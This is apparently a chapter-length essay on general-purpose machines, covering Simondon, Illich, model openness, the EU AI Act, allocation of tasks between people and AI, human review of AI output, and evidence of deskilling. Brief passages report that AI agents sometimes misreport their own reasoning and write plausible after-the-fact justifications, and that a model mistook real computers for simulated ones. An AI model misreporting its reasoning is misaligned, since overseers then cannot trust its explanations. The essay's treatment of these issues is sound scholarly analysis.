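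### Simondon's open machine

Besides cost, there is a technical argument for machines that serve many ends. Simondon (1958) argued in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* that a fully automatic machine is technically poor.

Simondon argued that automatism is a fairly low degree of technical perfection. To make a machine run by itself, designers have to fix its operation in advance, and each choice they fix rules out other things the machine could have done. For example, a machine that wraps one size of biscuit packet unattended can't wrap anything else. Simondon therefore rejected the assumption, which he attributed to people who idolise machines, that a machine gets better as it gets more automatic. He concluded that the meaning of automation is more economic or social than technical.

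A better machine has what Simondon called a margin of indetermination. Its builders leave part of its operation undecided so that outside information can determine it, which makes it an open machine. Open machines can also work together because they respond to information, but Simondon thought they needed a person to interpret and coordinate them. He compared this person to a conductor, who sets the orchestra's tempo but also responds to how the musicians play.

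Computers were already general-purpose machines in 1958. Programming a computer narrows its margin of possible operation to suit a particular task. Because it has this margin, the same machine can work out cube roots or translate a simple text with a small vocabulary. Prompting a language model is recognisably a later form of the same practice.

Simondon's argument is weak where it infers that making a machine automatic reduces its possible uses. This is true of cam-controlled machines, but Devol's arm could run unattended all day and start a different job the next morning. Its other uses were unavailable only while a program was running. An AI agent is even less restricted, because it can change its approach halfway through a task. Simondon could reply that neither machine is fully automatic, since both keep a margin of indeterminacy, but that defence would make his claim nearly true by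 definition.

Simondon's view of the human role has a more serious problem. In 1958 people supplied most of the information that machines took in, so a machine open to information was also open to people. An agent can now respond to information without people being able to adjust it, because it gets information from web pages, test results and other agents, and can choose its next step without a conductor. The retailer's agent is very open to information, since anyone can email it, including fraudsters.

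### Illich's test

Ivan Illich, a Catholic priest and social critic, cared most about who decides what a machine is for. In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich (1973) called a tool convivial to the extent that anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they have chosen. He added that one person's use should not prevent another's, that users should need no certificate, and that the tool's existence should not oblige anyone to use it. He used "tool" very broadly, to include drills and power stations as well as school curricula and marriage laws.

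The telephone was Illich's example of a tool that passes. Anybody with a coin could ring whoever they chose and do business, declare love or pick a quarrel. Officials could listen in, but they couldn't decide what people said. Illich thought the same points applied to the post and to a typical Mexican market. A tool could pass even if its engineering was advanced. Most hand tools pass as well, unless an institution restricts them. The law may reserve dentists' drills for licence holders, or manufacturers may build cars that nobody can repair with pliers and a screwdriver.

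Illich would have kept some tools that fail the test. Ocean-going ships are designed for one purpose, and trains have to stop at a limited number of points on a schedule. A convivial society could keep both, provided it also had enough tools that help people pursue their own goals. Illich offered the criteria as guidelines and warned against applying them mechanically, so it makes more sense to ask how far a technology meets them than whether it passes or fails.

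### Three things "general-purpose" can mean

Illich considered the telephone convivial, which is puzzling if a good general-purpose technology must be open. The computer scientists Quinton and Stefani note in *Conviviality for Digital Degrowth* that the telephone system of the 1970s was closed. Its users couldn't program it or build new services on it, as people later did with the internet. Quinton and Stefani leave open whether Illich was wrong or whether a system that offers one simple service can be both closed and convivial.

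The puzzle mostly goes away if we separate three senses of "general-purpose": the range of tasks a machine can do, the user's freedom to set its purpose, and the machine's openness to inspection, repair and change. The telephone only carried speech, but callers could use it for almost any purpose, though they had very little access to the equipment. Devol's robot arm was general-purpose in other senses. Its owner could change every movement, while the worker standing next to it might have no say at all.

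| | Range of tasks | Freedom to set the purpose | Openness to inspection, repair and change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cam machine | One | Almost none after it is built | A mechanic can see and repair the parts, but a new job needs new cams |
| 1970s telephone | One, carrying speech | Very wide for any caller | Very little for callers |
| Devol's arm | Many, if they consist of repeated movements | Wide for the owner, little for the worker | The owner can record any step again |
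| Closed language model | Very wide | Wide, within the provider's rules | Little beyond prompts and settings |
| Open-weight language model | Very wide, usually with somewhat less ability | Wider, subject to any licence | Anyone with the hardware can copy and retrain it, but nobody can fully explain it |

A closed model runs on its provider's computers, and customers send it text and receive text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and retrain the model.

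Open-weight and closed models are close in the range of tasks they can do. In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step towards a less dystopian future* (2025), the computer scientist Raffel notes that estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones vary, but are usually around six months. The largest open-weight models are too big for an ordinary computer, but Raffel gives the example of a smaller one, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, that runs at a useful speed on a laptop and scores about as well on one index as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from 2025. OCUL's *Open-Weight AI Models for Local and Private Use* (2026), a post by a group of Ontario university libraries, recommends local models for practical jobs such as generating catalogue data and analysing documents.

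Open-weight and closed models differ more in how freely the user can set the purpose. The provider of a closed model can refuse kinds of use, raise the price or close an account. Raffel points out that providers frequently retire versions that customers rely on, whereas someone with a copy of an open-weight model can run the same version as long as the hardware lasts. But this freedom belongs to whoever configures the system. If an airline sets up a chatbot that discusses only flights, passengers have no more freedom with an open-weight model than with a closed one.

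The difference is greatest in openness, but even open-weight models are only partly open. Raffel notes that providers of closed models generally hide the models' written reasoning and how they carry information between sessions. Owners of an open-weight model can examine all of this, along with every weight. But developers usually withhold the training data, and no one can tell from the weights alone why the model gave a particular answer.

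Repairing a general-purpose model is harder still. In the posthumous essay *Technical Mentality*, Simondon (2006) made it a condition of technical thinking that the parts of a thing be relatively detachable from the whole. A mechanic can replace a worn bearing in a lathe without changing the rest of the machine. A language model's knowledge is spread over weights that also serve many other tasks, so retraining it to correct one mistake can introduce others. An open-weight model is therefore hard to repair, even though it is easy to change. The software around the model is closer to Simondon's ideal, because an engineer can remove a tool or swap in a different model without changing the other parts.

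Most people can't use much of this openness. Even Raffel, who favours local models, describes the bewildering choices involved in setting one up, including which models fit the hardware, which compressed version to use and which software to run it with. Owners of local models also depend on large companies for new ones. Raffel worries that these companies will publish fewer as costs rise, and would like more public investment.

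### Whether explanations open a closed system

Explainable AI methods show people why a system produced a particular result. For instance, a lender's system might report that a low income and a missed payment counted most against an applicant. In *Openness and Closure*, Morato, Viana and Reigeluth (2025) ask whether such methods could turn AI into something like Simondon's open machine.

A loan applicant who knows which factors counted in the decision can spot a wrong entry or find out what difference a higher income would make. Morato and colleagues argue that the lender should also show where it got the data and how it chose and weighted the criteria. Applicants could use this information to negotiate, join a pressure group or take collective legal action. On this account, an explanation succeeds only if it changes what the recipient understands and can do. A page of text might explain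 the decision to an engineer but not to the applicant.

Explanations can also create an illusion of understanding, because if developers simplify too much, users may feel in control while knowing no more about the actual process. In an example from Morato and colleagues, ChatGPT was asked how it had counted the days between two dates and displayed a few lines of Python code. The code undermines the idea that the program thinks like a person, but someone who can't read Python mainly learns that experts understand these things and they don't. The paper's plain-language summary gives another example, scholarly papers that come with AI-generated summaries. According to a footnote, an AI also generated the plain-language summary, although the author checked it.

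Even a good explanation gives its recipient no power over the system. A rejected loan applicant may understand the lender's rule perfectly and still be unable to change it. Most current methods don't let users modify anything, and Morato and colleagues observe that most platforms actively try to stop users from "gaming the system". Lenders have a fair reason to do so, since some applicants would use a full account of the rules to hide that they are a bad risk.

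The paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't measure how often explanations enlighten or mislead people. For language models, the value of an explanation depends largely on whether it is true. If the Python code produced the number of days, a user can run it again and check. If the model wrote the code afterwards as a plausible justification, even an expert who understands every line learns nothing about how the model reached its answer. Because there is evidence that agents sometimes misreport their own reasoning, an explanation that users can test is much more useful than one that only sounds plausible.

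### Is a language model a convivial tool?

The best argument that generative AI is convivial in Illich's sense is that people can use it in ordinary language. In the past, people who wanted a computer to do something new had to learn programming or pay a programmer. Now they can describe what they want. Brake sets out this case in *The Anti-conviviality of Generative AI* before arguing against it, and acknowledges that almost anyone can now get from an idea to a working prototype. Taken one by one and read literally, Illich's conditions also suit a public chatbot well, about as well as they suit the telephone. The chatbot is easy to use, people can use it as often or as seldom as they like, they need no certificate, and one person's use barely affects another's.

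Unlike the telephone, however, a language model produces words of its own. Illich thought a convivial tool lets users express their own meaning, and he approved of the telephone because no bureaucrat could define what people said on it. A language model's provider has some of that power, because its training influences which requests the model refuses, what advice it gives and what tone it takes. The provider can also change all of these overnight for all users at once.

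Brake, an engineering professor, compares generative AI to a black-box factory. People put in raw materials and take out a product without gaining the skill they would have built by making it themselves, and they come to depend on the factory. How much skill people lose is an empirical question that belongs with the division of work between people and machines, but the dependence is clear when a company builds its business on a model that the provider then retires.

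Under the strict definition of conviviality in Hot or Cool's *Convivial Technology*, users must be able to master, change and repair a technology without experts, and it must need no heavy infrastructure and very few natural resources. Language models clearly fail this test, but so would the telephone network, which Illich praised. The definition describes small-scale technology in general, so failing to meet it is little evidence of a fault specific to AI.

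Quinton and Stefani suggest a more useful standard in their discussion of office software. They want systems that staff could disconnect entirely, if necessary, without harming themselves or the people they serve. The retailer could test this by switching its agent off for a week. If the staff can still resolve complaints, the agent is a tool they have chosen to use; if they can't, it has become closer to what Illich called a radical monopoly, a technology so dominant that people can no longer do without it. The same agent might pass this test in its first month and fail it in its third year, after the experienced staff have left.

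In *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, Michael Sacasas objects to treating AI as a tool at all. People can pick up a tool and put it down, Sacasas argues, but AI is an environment that changes how they perceive and judge things, however carefully they use it. Illich eventually came to a similar view and thought his own earlier work inadequate, because the age of tools had given way to an age of systems that nobody can stand outside. If this is right, the freedom to choose a purpose is worth less than it seems, because the technology influences which purposes people think of. The essay's evidence is thin. It includes a lunch conversation and a message from a reader at a very large company, which Sacasas acknowledges is anecdotal. The objection is also more convincing for someone who consults a model all day than for a tourist who translates a menu.

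A language model can be convivial for an occasional user who has alternatives, but it becomes less so as people come to rely on a provider they can't influence. As remedies, Brake proposes letting people run and modify the models themselves, and narrowing the scope of each application so that users can understand what it does in a particular field. Narrowing the scope increases openness but reduces the range of tasks, and safety engineers would also favour it.

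### One model, two sets of hazards

Hazard analysis starts from an intended use, but a general-purpose model has no particular one. For example, two companies could build products on the same language model, one for translation and one for drug dosing.

A travel company makes an app that translates menus and street signs. Its engineers can list what might go wrong, such as a clumsy phrase, a rude one or a missing allergy warning. Most of these errors do little harm, and a puzzled diner can ask the waiter. A missing allergy warning is serious, so the app shows the original text beside the translation and tells people with allergies to check with the staff.

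A medical software company uses the model to suggest doses for children in hospital. If the correct dose of a drug is 5 milligrams per kilogram, a child who weighs 20 kilograms, or about 44 pounds, should get 100 milligrams. If the notes give the weight as 44 and the model treats this as kilograms, it will suggest 220 milligrams, more than twice the right amount. A misplaced decimal point could turn the correct 100 milligrams into 1,000. The model might also fail to account for weak kidneys or a second medicine that makes the usual dose dangerous. A nurse may well not notice that 220 milligrams is wrong, because it would be correct for a bigger child. The engineers might therefore use the model only to find the relevant facts in the notes. Ordinary software would then calculate the dose, compare the weight with the child's age and reject any dose above a fixed maximum, and a pharmacist would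 approve the result.

Both products use identical weights, but their hazards differ because different people rely on the output, and because mistakes differ in their consequences and in how easy they are to notice. Test results from one product also don't carry over to the other. The rule of three holds only if the trials resemble real use, so 3,000 menus translated without a serious mistake would give no upper bound on the rate of dosing errors.

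The two uses are also hard to separate. If the app translates a prescription label but leaves the word "once" in "once a day" in English, a Spanish-speaking parent could read it as an instruction to give eleven doses, because "once" means eleven in Spanish. And someone who types a question about a dose into the app may get an answer instead of a translation, since the model can still do both. The travel company could make the app safer by making it less general, either by adding a filter or by switching to a smaller model that can only translate.

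The developer of the underlying model has a harder job because it must consider both products and thousands of others. It can test the model's medical knowledge and train the model to be cautious about doses, but caution that protects a parent may obstruct a pharmacist who needs the figure quickly. The model often can't distinguish the two users. Here safety conflicts directly with the user's freedom to set the purpose.

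Openness also conflicts with safety. Raffel regards malicious use as the greater concern about open-weight models, because users can retrain them to remove their safety training and no provider's filter blocks misuse. Raffel proposes making the safety training so hard to remove that misuse becomes unattractive, and doesn't conclude that models should stay closed. Safety training that durable is still a research goal. The owner of a press can also remove its guard, but can't send copies of the unguarded press to a million people, as a user could with a retrained model.

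### How the AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the lack of an intended use by dividing duties between the companies that make general-purpose models and those that build particular systems on them. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different systems. An AI system, by contrast, has an intended purpose, which is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

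Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a general-purpose model doesn't have to analyse every use. It must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Makers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the documentation or the information for those companies, unless their models carry what the Act calls systemic risk.

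The EU AI Act places extra duties on makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Makers must test these models, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Because these duties are based on what a model can do, they can partly replace hazard analysis when the model has no specific intended use. But they concern large-scale harm, such as help with building weapons, and don't address harm as small in scale as a wrong dose for one child.

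Responsibility for that hazard falls to the company that builds the dosing software. Software that guides treatment generally counts as a medical device in EU law, and the Act as adopted classes AI as high-risk when it is part of a device that needs an outside assessment. Once the high-risk duties take effect, the company will have to identify and reduce the risks of the intended purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, test the system and arrange for human oversight. The travel company will have few comparable duties, although its app uses the same model.

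Other industries divide responsibility in much the same way. A steelmaker certifies the strength of its steel and leaves the crane's designer to work out the loads and analyse the hazards. But an AI model's maker has no equivalent of a certified strength to pass on. It can report that the model answered 95% of the questions in a medical exam correctly, but the medical software company can't calculate from this how often the model will misread a child's weight. The company has to measure that itself, and repeat much of the work when the maker replaces the model with a new version.

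The Act also covers new uses of general-purpose systems. If a hospital changes a general chatbot's intended purpose to setting doses, and the system becomes high-risk as a result, the hospital takes on the duties of a provider. This makes the organisation that chose the new use responsible for it, and gives hospitals a strong reason to analyse such a use before adopting it.

Most of this doesn't apply to a parent who asks the same chatbot at home how much medicine to give a child. The chatbot's maker hasn't offered it as dosing software, and the Act places no duties on people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Liability law may give the family a claim if something goes wrong, but the Act doesn't require anyone to assess the hazards of that use before the parent asks.

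## Which tasks people should keep

Once an organisation has decided what a machine is for, it has to decide which parts of the job to leave to people. Engineers call this function allocation and have two rival rules for it. Under the comparison rule, each task goes to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. Under the skill rule, designers start from what skilled workers know and build machines that use and add to that knowledge. The rules often conflict, because a task that a machine does better may also be how people learn the rest of the job.

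### Fitts's list and Jordan's objection

The comparison rule goes back to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts was working on a better air traffic control system. Fitts and his colleagues thought people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling the right part of it, generalising from particular cases, and using judgement. They thought machines were better at reacting fast, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer could use this list to assign each task in a job to a person or a machine.

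Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, pointed out that sensors and computers had overtaken people on many of the abilities that Fitts listed as human strengths. An allocation made under the comparison rule is valid only while the comparison holds, which for AI may be only months. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, drew up a new list of human advantages, including reliability on long tasks, handling genuinely novel problems and knowing when one is wrong. They acknowledged that several such gaps had narrowed or closed while they were writing.

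In 1963 another psychologist, Nehemiah Jordan, argued that comparing people with machines was a mistake. To make the comparison, an engineer first has to describe the task in measurable terms, such as speed or error rate. Once that description exists, somebody can usually build a machine that meets it better than a person does. If designers follow the comparison rule consistently, people end up with whatever engineers haven't yet described, and these leftover tasks may not add up to a sensible job. Lisanne Bainbridge later counted this problem among the "ironies of automation".

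Jordan thought that people and machines complement each other. People are flexible but inconsistent, and machines are the reverse. Designers should therefore ask how the two can do a task together, and should give people work that is interesting enough to do well.

This contrast fits a lathe better than a language model, which is flexible and may answer the same question differently at different times. But Jordan's argument doesn't depend entirely on the contrast, because two workers with similar strengths can still help each other if they make mistakes on different cases. For AI, then, a lot depends on whether people can catch its mistakes.

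### Billings's three reasons for keeping a pilot

By 1991, automation could do nearly all of the continuous control of an airliner and most of the separate tasks in a flight. Billings gave three reasons why airlines should still keep the pilot. People are excellent at detecting signals in noise, can reason effectively under uncertainty, and are capable of abstraction. Together, these abilities let them cope with failures that no designer foresaw.

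One of Billings's examples was the United Airlines DC-10 that crashed at Sioux City in 1989. Its tail engine broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, which left the crew without normal flight controls. They steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. They had no procedure for this and no autopilot mode that could have done it. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived.

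All three reasons have weakened as general claims about what computers can't do. Machine learning systems now routinely detect signals in noise, although they don't always do it better than people. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes experiments in which people and an AI system tried to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds in photographs. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks, while people working alone were right 55% of the time on the reviews and 81% on the birds. Under the comparison rule, the AI would check the reviews and people would identify the birds, so "detecting signals in noise" is too broad a category to assign to either side.

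Researchers have tested abstraction with ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles. Margondai and colleagues report that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, while the leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

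Medical diagnosis is a good test of reasoning under uncertainty, because a doctor must choose questions and tests before knowing what is wrong. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents as if they were a panel of doctors. The system started with a patient's initial complaint and asked for more information step by step. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians. On 325 emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

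The physicians could consult reference materials, but each worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or medical teams usually handle cases as complex as the journal's, and that the study included neither. The baseline matters a good deal because in an earlier version of the research, which Margondai and colleagues discuss, 21 physicians without search engines averaged only 20% on the journal's cases.

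Most of the system's accuracy came from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 78.9% on the journal's cases, and the panel arrangement added only about four percentage points, though it also cut the estimated cost of testing. Under the comparison rule, much of this diagnostic reasoning would therefore probably go to an ordinary model. The whole consultation would not, because the study was a simulation, and a real patient may be frightened, forget a symptom or describe a pain badly.

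AI agents also run into unforeseen situations, so the need to cope with them remains. Claude Mythos 5's reasoning under uncertainty failed when it mistook real computers for simulated ones. Billings's reasons are now more useful as questions about a particular job. An airline or hospital has to find out whether its staff would do better than the AI in the situations the AI handles badly.

### Whether people improve an AI's results

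Many organisations assign a task to both a person and an AI, usually with the AI making a recommendation and the person deciding. Vaccaro and colleagues tested how well this works by combining the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation). Across 370 effects, combinations of humans and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, an organisation that cared only about measured performance would have done better to let the stronger of the two work alone.

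The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The bird and hotel experiments followed the same pattern. With the AI's help, people identified 90% of the birds, better than either managed alone. On the hotel reviews, the pair scored 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

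Most of these systems were simple by current standards, so the result could have been a product of older AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gives some support for this, noting that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023.

The newer evidence mostly confirms the original result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. As of 26 October 2026, it covered 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals from the two analyses overlap, so this isn't good evidence that the shortfall has grown.

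Only 171 of the 1,955 effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and these may be unusual. The researchers themselves checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

A 2024 clinical trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised by Margondai and colleagues, shows how large the loss can be. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians gained almost nothing from access to a model that outperformed them.

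Jordan's view that people and machines complement each other has more support when each does a different part of the job. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing what the AI suggested. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance. Their results suggested a gain, but three experiments were too few to establish one. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work. This was an exploratory comparison between different experiments, so another difference between them may explain the result.

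### When review makes an AI less accurate

A simple calculation shows how a competent reviewer can make a good AI worse. Suppose the AI is right with probability a. When it is wrong, the reviewer notices and puts in the right answer with probability d. When it is right, the reviewer mistakenly changes the answer with probability f. The final answer can be right because the AI was right and the reviewer left it alone, or because the AI was wrong and the reviewer fixed it:

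P(right) = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

For example, a reviewer might correct 40% of the AI's errors (d = 0.40) and spoil 5% of its right answers (f = 0.05). If the AI is right 80% of the time, it gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the reviewer fixes 80 of them. The reviewer also spoils 40 of the 800 right answers. Review therefore raises the number of right answers from 800 to 840, and accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84.

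Now suppose the developer improves the AI until it is right 95% of the time. The same reviewer fixes 20 of the 50 errors and spoils about 47 of the 950 right answers, so accuracy falls from 95% to about 92%. The reviewer is as good as before but has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil.

Review breaks even when the reviewer fixes as many answers as they spoil:

(1 − a)d = af, so a = d/(d + f)

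For this reviewer, the break-even point is 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. Review helps below that point and hurts above it. A reviewer who spoils only 1% of right answers has a break-even point of about 0.98, so learning not to change right answers can matter as much as learning to catch wrong ones.

The formula can also be applied to the bird and hotel experiments. The AI got 27% of the birds wrong, and people working with it raised the score by 17 points, so they must have corrected at least 17/27 of its errors, or 63%. On the hotel reviews, they lowered the score from 73% to 69%, so they must have changed at least 4/73 of its right answers to wrong ones, about 5.5%, and more if they also corrected some of its errors.

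Jordan's idea of complementary partners works only if the two partners make mistakes on different cases. If the same cases are hard for both the reviewer and the AI, d will be low no matter how able the reviewer is. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a threshold beyond which a team that combines its members' answers according to their confidence cannot outperform its best member.

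Some mistakes do much more harm than others, so whether review is worthwhile doesn't depend on accuracy alone. In the example with the 95% accurate AI, the reviewer fixes 20 answers and spoils about 47, so review is still worthwhile if each error fixed would have done at least 2.4 times as much harm as each error added. A pharmacist who occasionally delays a correct dose by querying it, but catches a tenfold overdose, easily meets this condition. If the pharmacist's changes sometimes produce overdoses too, the case for review is much weaker.

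An organisation can also choose which answers to review. Suppose the 95% accurate AI can pick out the hardest fifth of cases, and that it is right on 80% of those and 98.75% of the rest. If the reviewer checks only the hard cases, accuracy rises to 84% on those and from 95% to 95.8% overall. This takes a fifth of the time needed to review everything, and the result is more accurate.

Leaving the hard cases to people works only if the AI can identify which cases it is likely to get wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models gave confidence ratings of 80 to 100% whether or not their answers were right. That study is old, and an organisation would do better to measure its own model's accuracy on the cases the model flags.

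The calculation treats d and f as fixed, but both depend on the reviewer's skill and attention. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read job applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. An organisation that measured its reviewers while its AI was mediocre therefore can't assume they will catch the same share of errors once the AI is good. If people also lose skill because the AI does most of the work, the comparison rule weakens the abilities it relies on for review. The skill rule addresses this problem directly.

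### Cooley and the Lucas Plan

In the 1970s, Mike Cooley was a design engineer and trade unionist at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft parts that planned to cut jobs. In 1976 its workers responded with the Lucas Plan, in which they proposed about 150 products that the company could make with its existing skills and equipment, including kidney machines and heat pumps. Gill (2016), in *Architect or Bee?*, calls Cooley the architect of the plan and describes it as the foundation of the human-centred movement in Britain.

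The workers applied the skill rule directly in some of their proposed products, such as telechiric devices, which are remote-controlled arms that copy an operator's movements. A skilled fitter could use one to repair an undersea pipe from the safety of a ship. An autonomous robot would also keep the fitter out of the water, but its designers would have to anticipate every repair, and the fitter's skill would go unused. The company's management rejected the plan.

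In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley (1987) objected to the usual way of dividing work between people and computers. Engineers saw people as slow and unreliable but creative, and computers as fast and reliable but uncreative, so they proposed giving the routine parts of design to the computer and leaving the creative parts to people. Cooley called this Taylorist. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the founder of "scientific management", moved the planning of factory work to managers, who told each worker exactly what to do and how. Cooley's objection applies to Jordan as much as to Fitts, because treating people and computers as complementary still divides the job between them.

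He argued that designers can't separate routine work from creative work so neatly. An engineer working through the figures for a bridge may notice halfway that a different shape would be better. If a computer produces all the figures at once, the engineer never reaches the point where the idea would have come. Much of this skill is tacit, meaning people can use it without being able to put it fully into words. A lathe operator may hear that a cutting tool is about to vibrate and ease it back, but be unable to describe the sound in writing.

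Cooley's evidence that computers were deskilling designers was thin. One of his cases was HARNESS, a system architects used to arrange predetermined building elements on a screen. Architects at a British Computer Society meeting said that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years struggled to find ordinary design work because employers thought they had lost their skills. This is second-hand evidence of what employers believed, and it doesn't show that the architects had actually lost their skills.

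### Four ways to automate a machine tool

The historian David Noble gave the best-known account of how a machine's design can determine who plans the work. In *Forces of Production* (1984), he compared two methods that American engineers developed after the Second World War for automating machine tools. In one, called record-playback, a machinist planned the cuts and made the first piece by hand while the equipment recorded the movements on magnetic tape. The machine then played back the tape to make copies.

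Numerical control moved the planning to an office. A programmer worked from a drawing, calculated where the tool should go and put the instructions on punched tape. The machinist loaded the metal, started the machine and watched it. Noble argued that record-playback was a workable alternative, and that managers and the US Air Force, which paid for much of the development, preferred numerical control largely because it took control of production away from machinists.

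Numerical control also had technical advantages, whatever the motives for adopting it. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curved surfaces. If no machinist can cut such a surface accurately by hand, there is no accurate cut to record. An engineer can also correct one number in a program, whereas a recording includes the machinist's slips. Noble's argument is therefore stronger for ordinary parts than for curved aircraft parts.

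Cooley described a third method, called analogic part programming. The machinist sees the workpiece and the cutting tool on a screen and "machines" the piece by turning a crank or moving a joystick. The computer converts those movements into instructions for the real tool. The machinist still works by hand and eye, needs no programming language and wastes no metal if the first attempt goes wrong. Cooley said that large companies and funding bodies had shown little enthusiasm for it, and blamed politics rather than technology.

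The control engineer Howard Rosenbrock took a similar approach in Manchester in the 1980s, when he led work on a human-centred lathe. The operator would program this computer-controlled machine on the shop floor, choosing the tools and the order of the cuts, while the computer did the calculations. Rosenbrock had already built design software on the same principle. It displayed how stable a control system was and how fast it responded, and the engineer used these displays to decide what to change. Rosenbrock contrasted this with what he called the "automated manual", software that reduces a designer's work to a sequence of simple choices.

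The table shows how each device divides planning from execution, with the coding agent from Anthropic's study for comparison.

| Device | Who plans the work | Who carries it out | What the worker practises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-operated lathe | The machinist | The machinist | Planning and cutting |
| Record-playback | The machinist, while cutting the first piece | The machinist once, then the machine | Planning and cutting, once per batch |
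| Numerical control | A programmer in an office | The machine | Loading, watching and occasional correction |
| Analogic part programming | The machinist, on a display | The machine | Planning the cuts by hand and eye |
| Rosenbrock's lathe | The machinist, helped by the computer's calculations | The machine | Planning, testing and correcting |
| AI coding agent | Mostly the user | Mostly the agent | Setting goals and judging results |

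The coding agent does quite well by Noble's standard. It takes over most of the execution and leaves most of the planning to its user, as Rosenbrock's lathe did. But the operators who programmed that lathe had usually spent years cutting metal by hand. A new programmer may never write much code without an agent, and Cooley would have doubted that anyone could learn to plan without that experience.

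AI also undermines one of Cooley's assumptions. He thought of automation as an attempt to build a worker's intelligence into a machine by describing it in symbols, which is hard to do with tacit knowledge. A machine learning system doesn't need such a description because it learns from examples of finished work by millions of people. In this respect it is closer to record-playback than to numerical control. Machines can therefore pick up some tacit skill, which makes it less certain that skilled people will always be needed, though those people are no less likely to lose their skill.

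### Evidence of deskilling

The most discussed evidence of AI deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth.

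If AI caused the whole drop, the result is alarming, because the 19 doctors were all experienced. But this was an observational study, and Margondai and colleagues list several objections from critics. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The researchers didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, although a real loss of skill should probably have reduced both.

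Three months also seems a short time for a doctor to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the AI's markers, in which case they might recover quickly. Until they did, their patients would be as badly off as if the skill had been lost.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides better evidence of cause and effect because it reports a randomised experiment. In it, 52 mostly junior software engineers worked on coding tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without help. The AI group averaged 50%, and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to review an AI's work. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes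 sooner, but that difference could easily have been chance.

How engineers used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged under 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain things, or asked conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65% or more. The engineers chose their own approach, so the better learners may have preferred to ask questions. The experiment also covered only one short session and measured a failure to learn rather than the loss of an existing skill. Still, the result fits Cooley's claim that people learn by doing the parts of a job that look routine.

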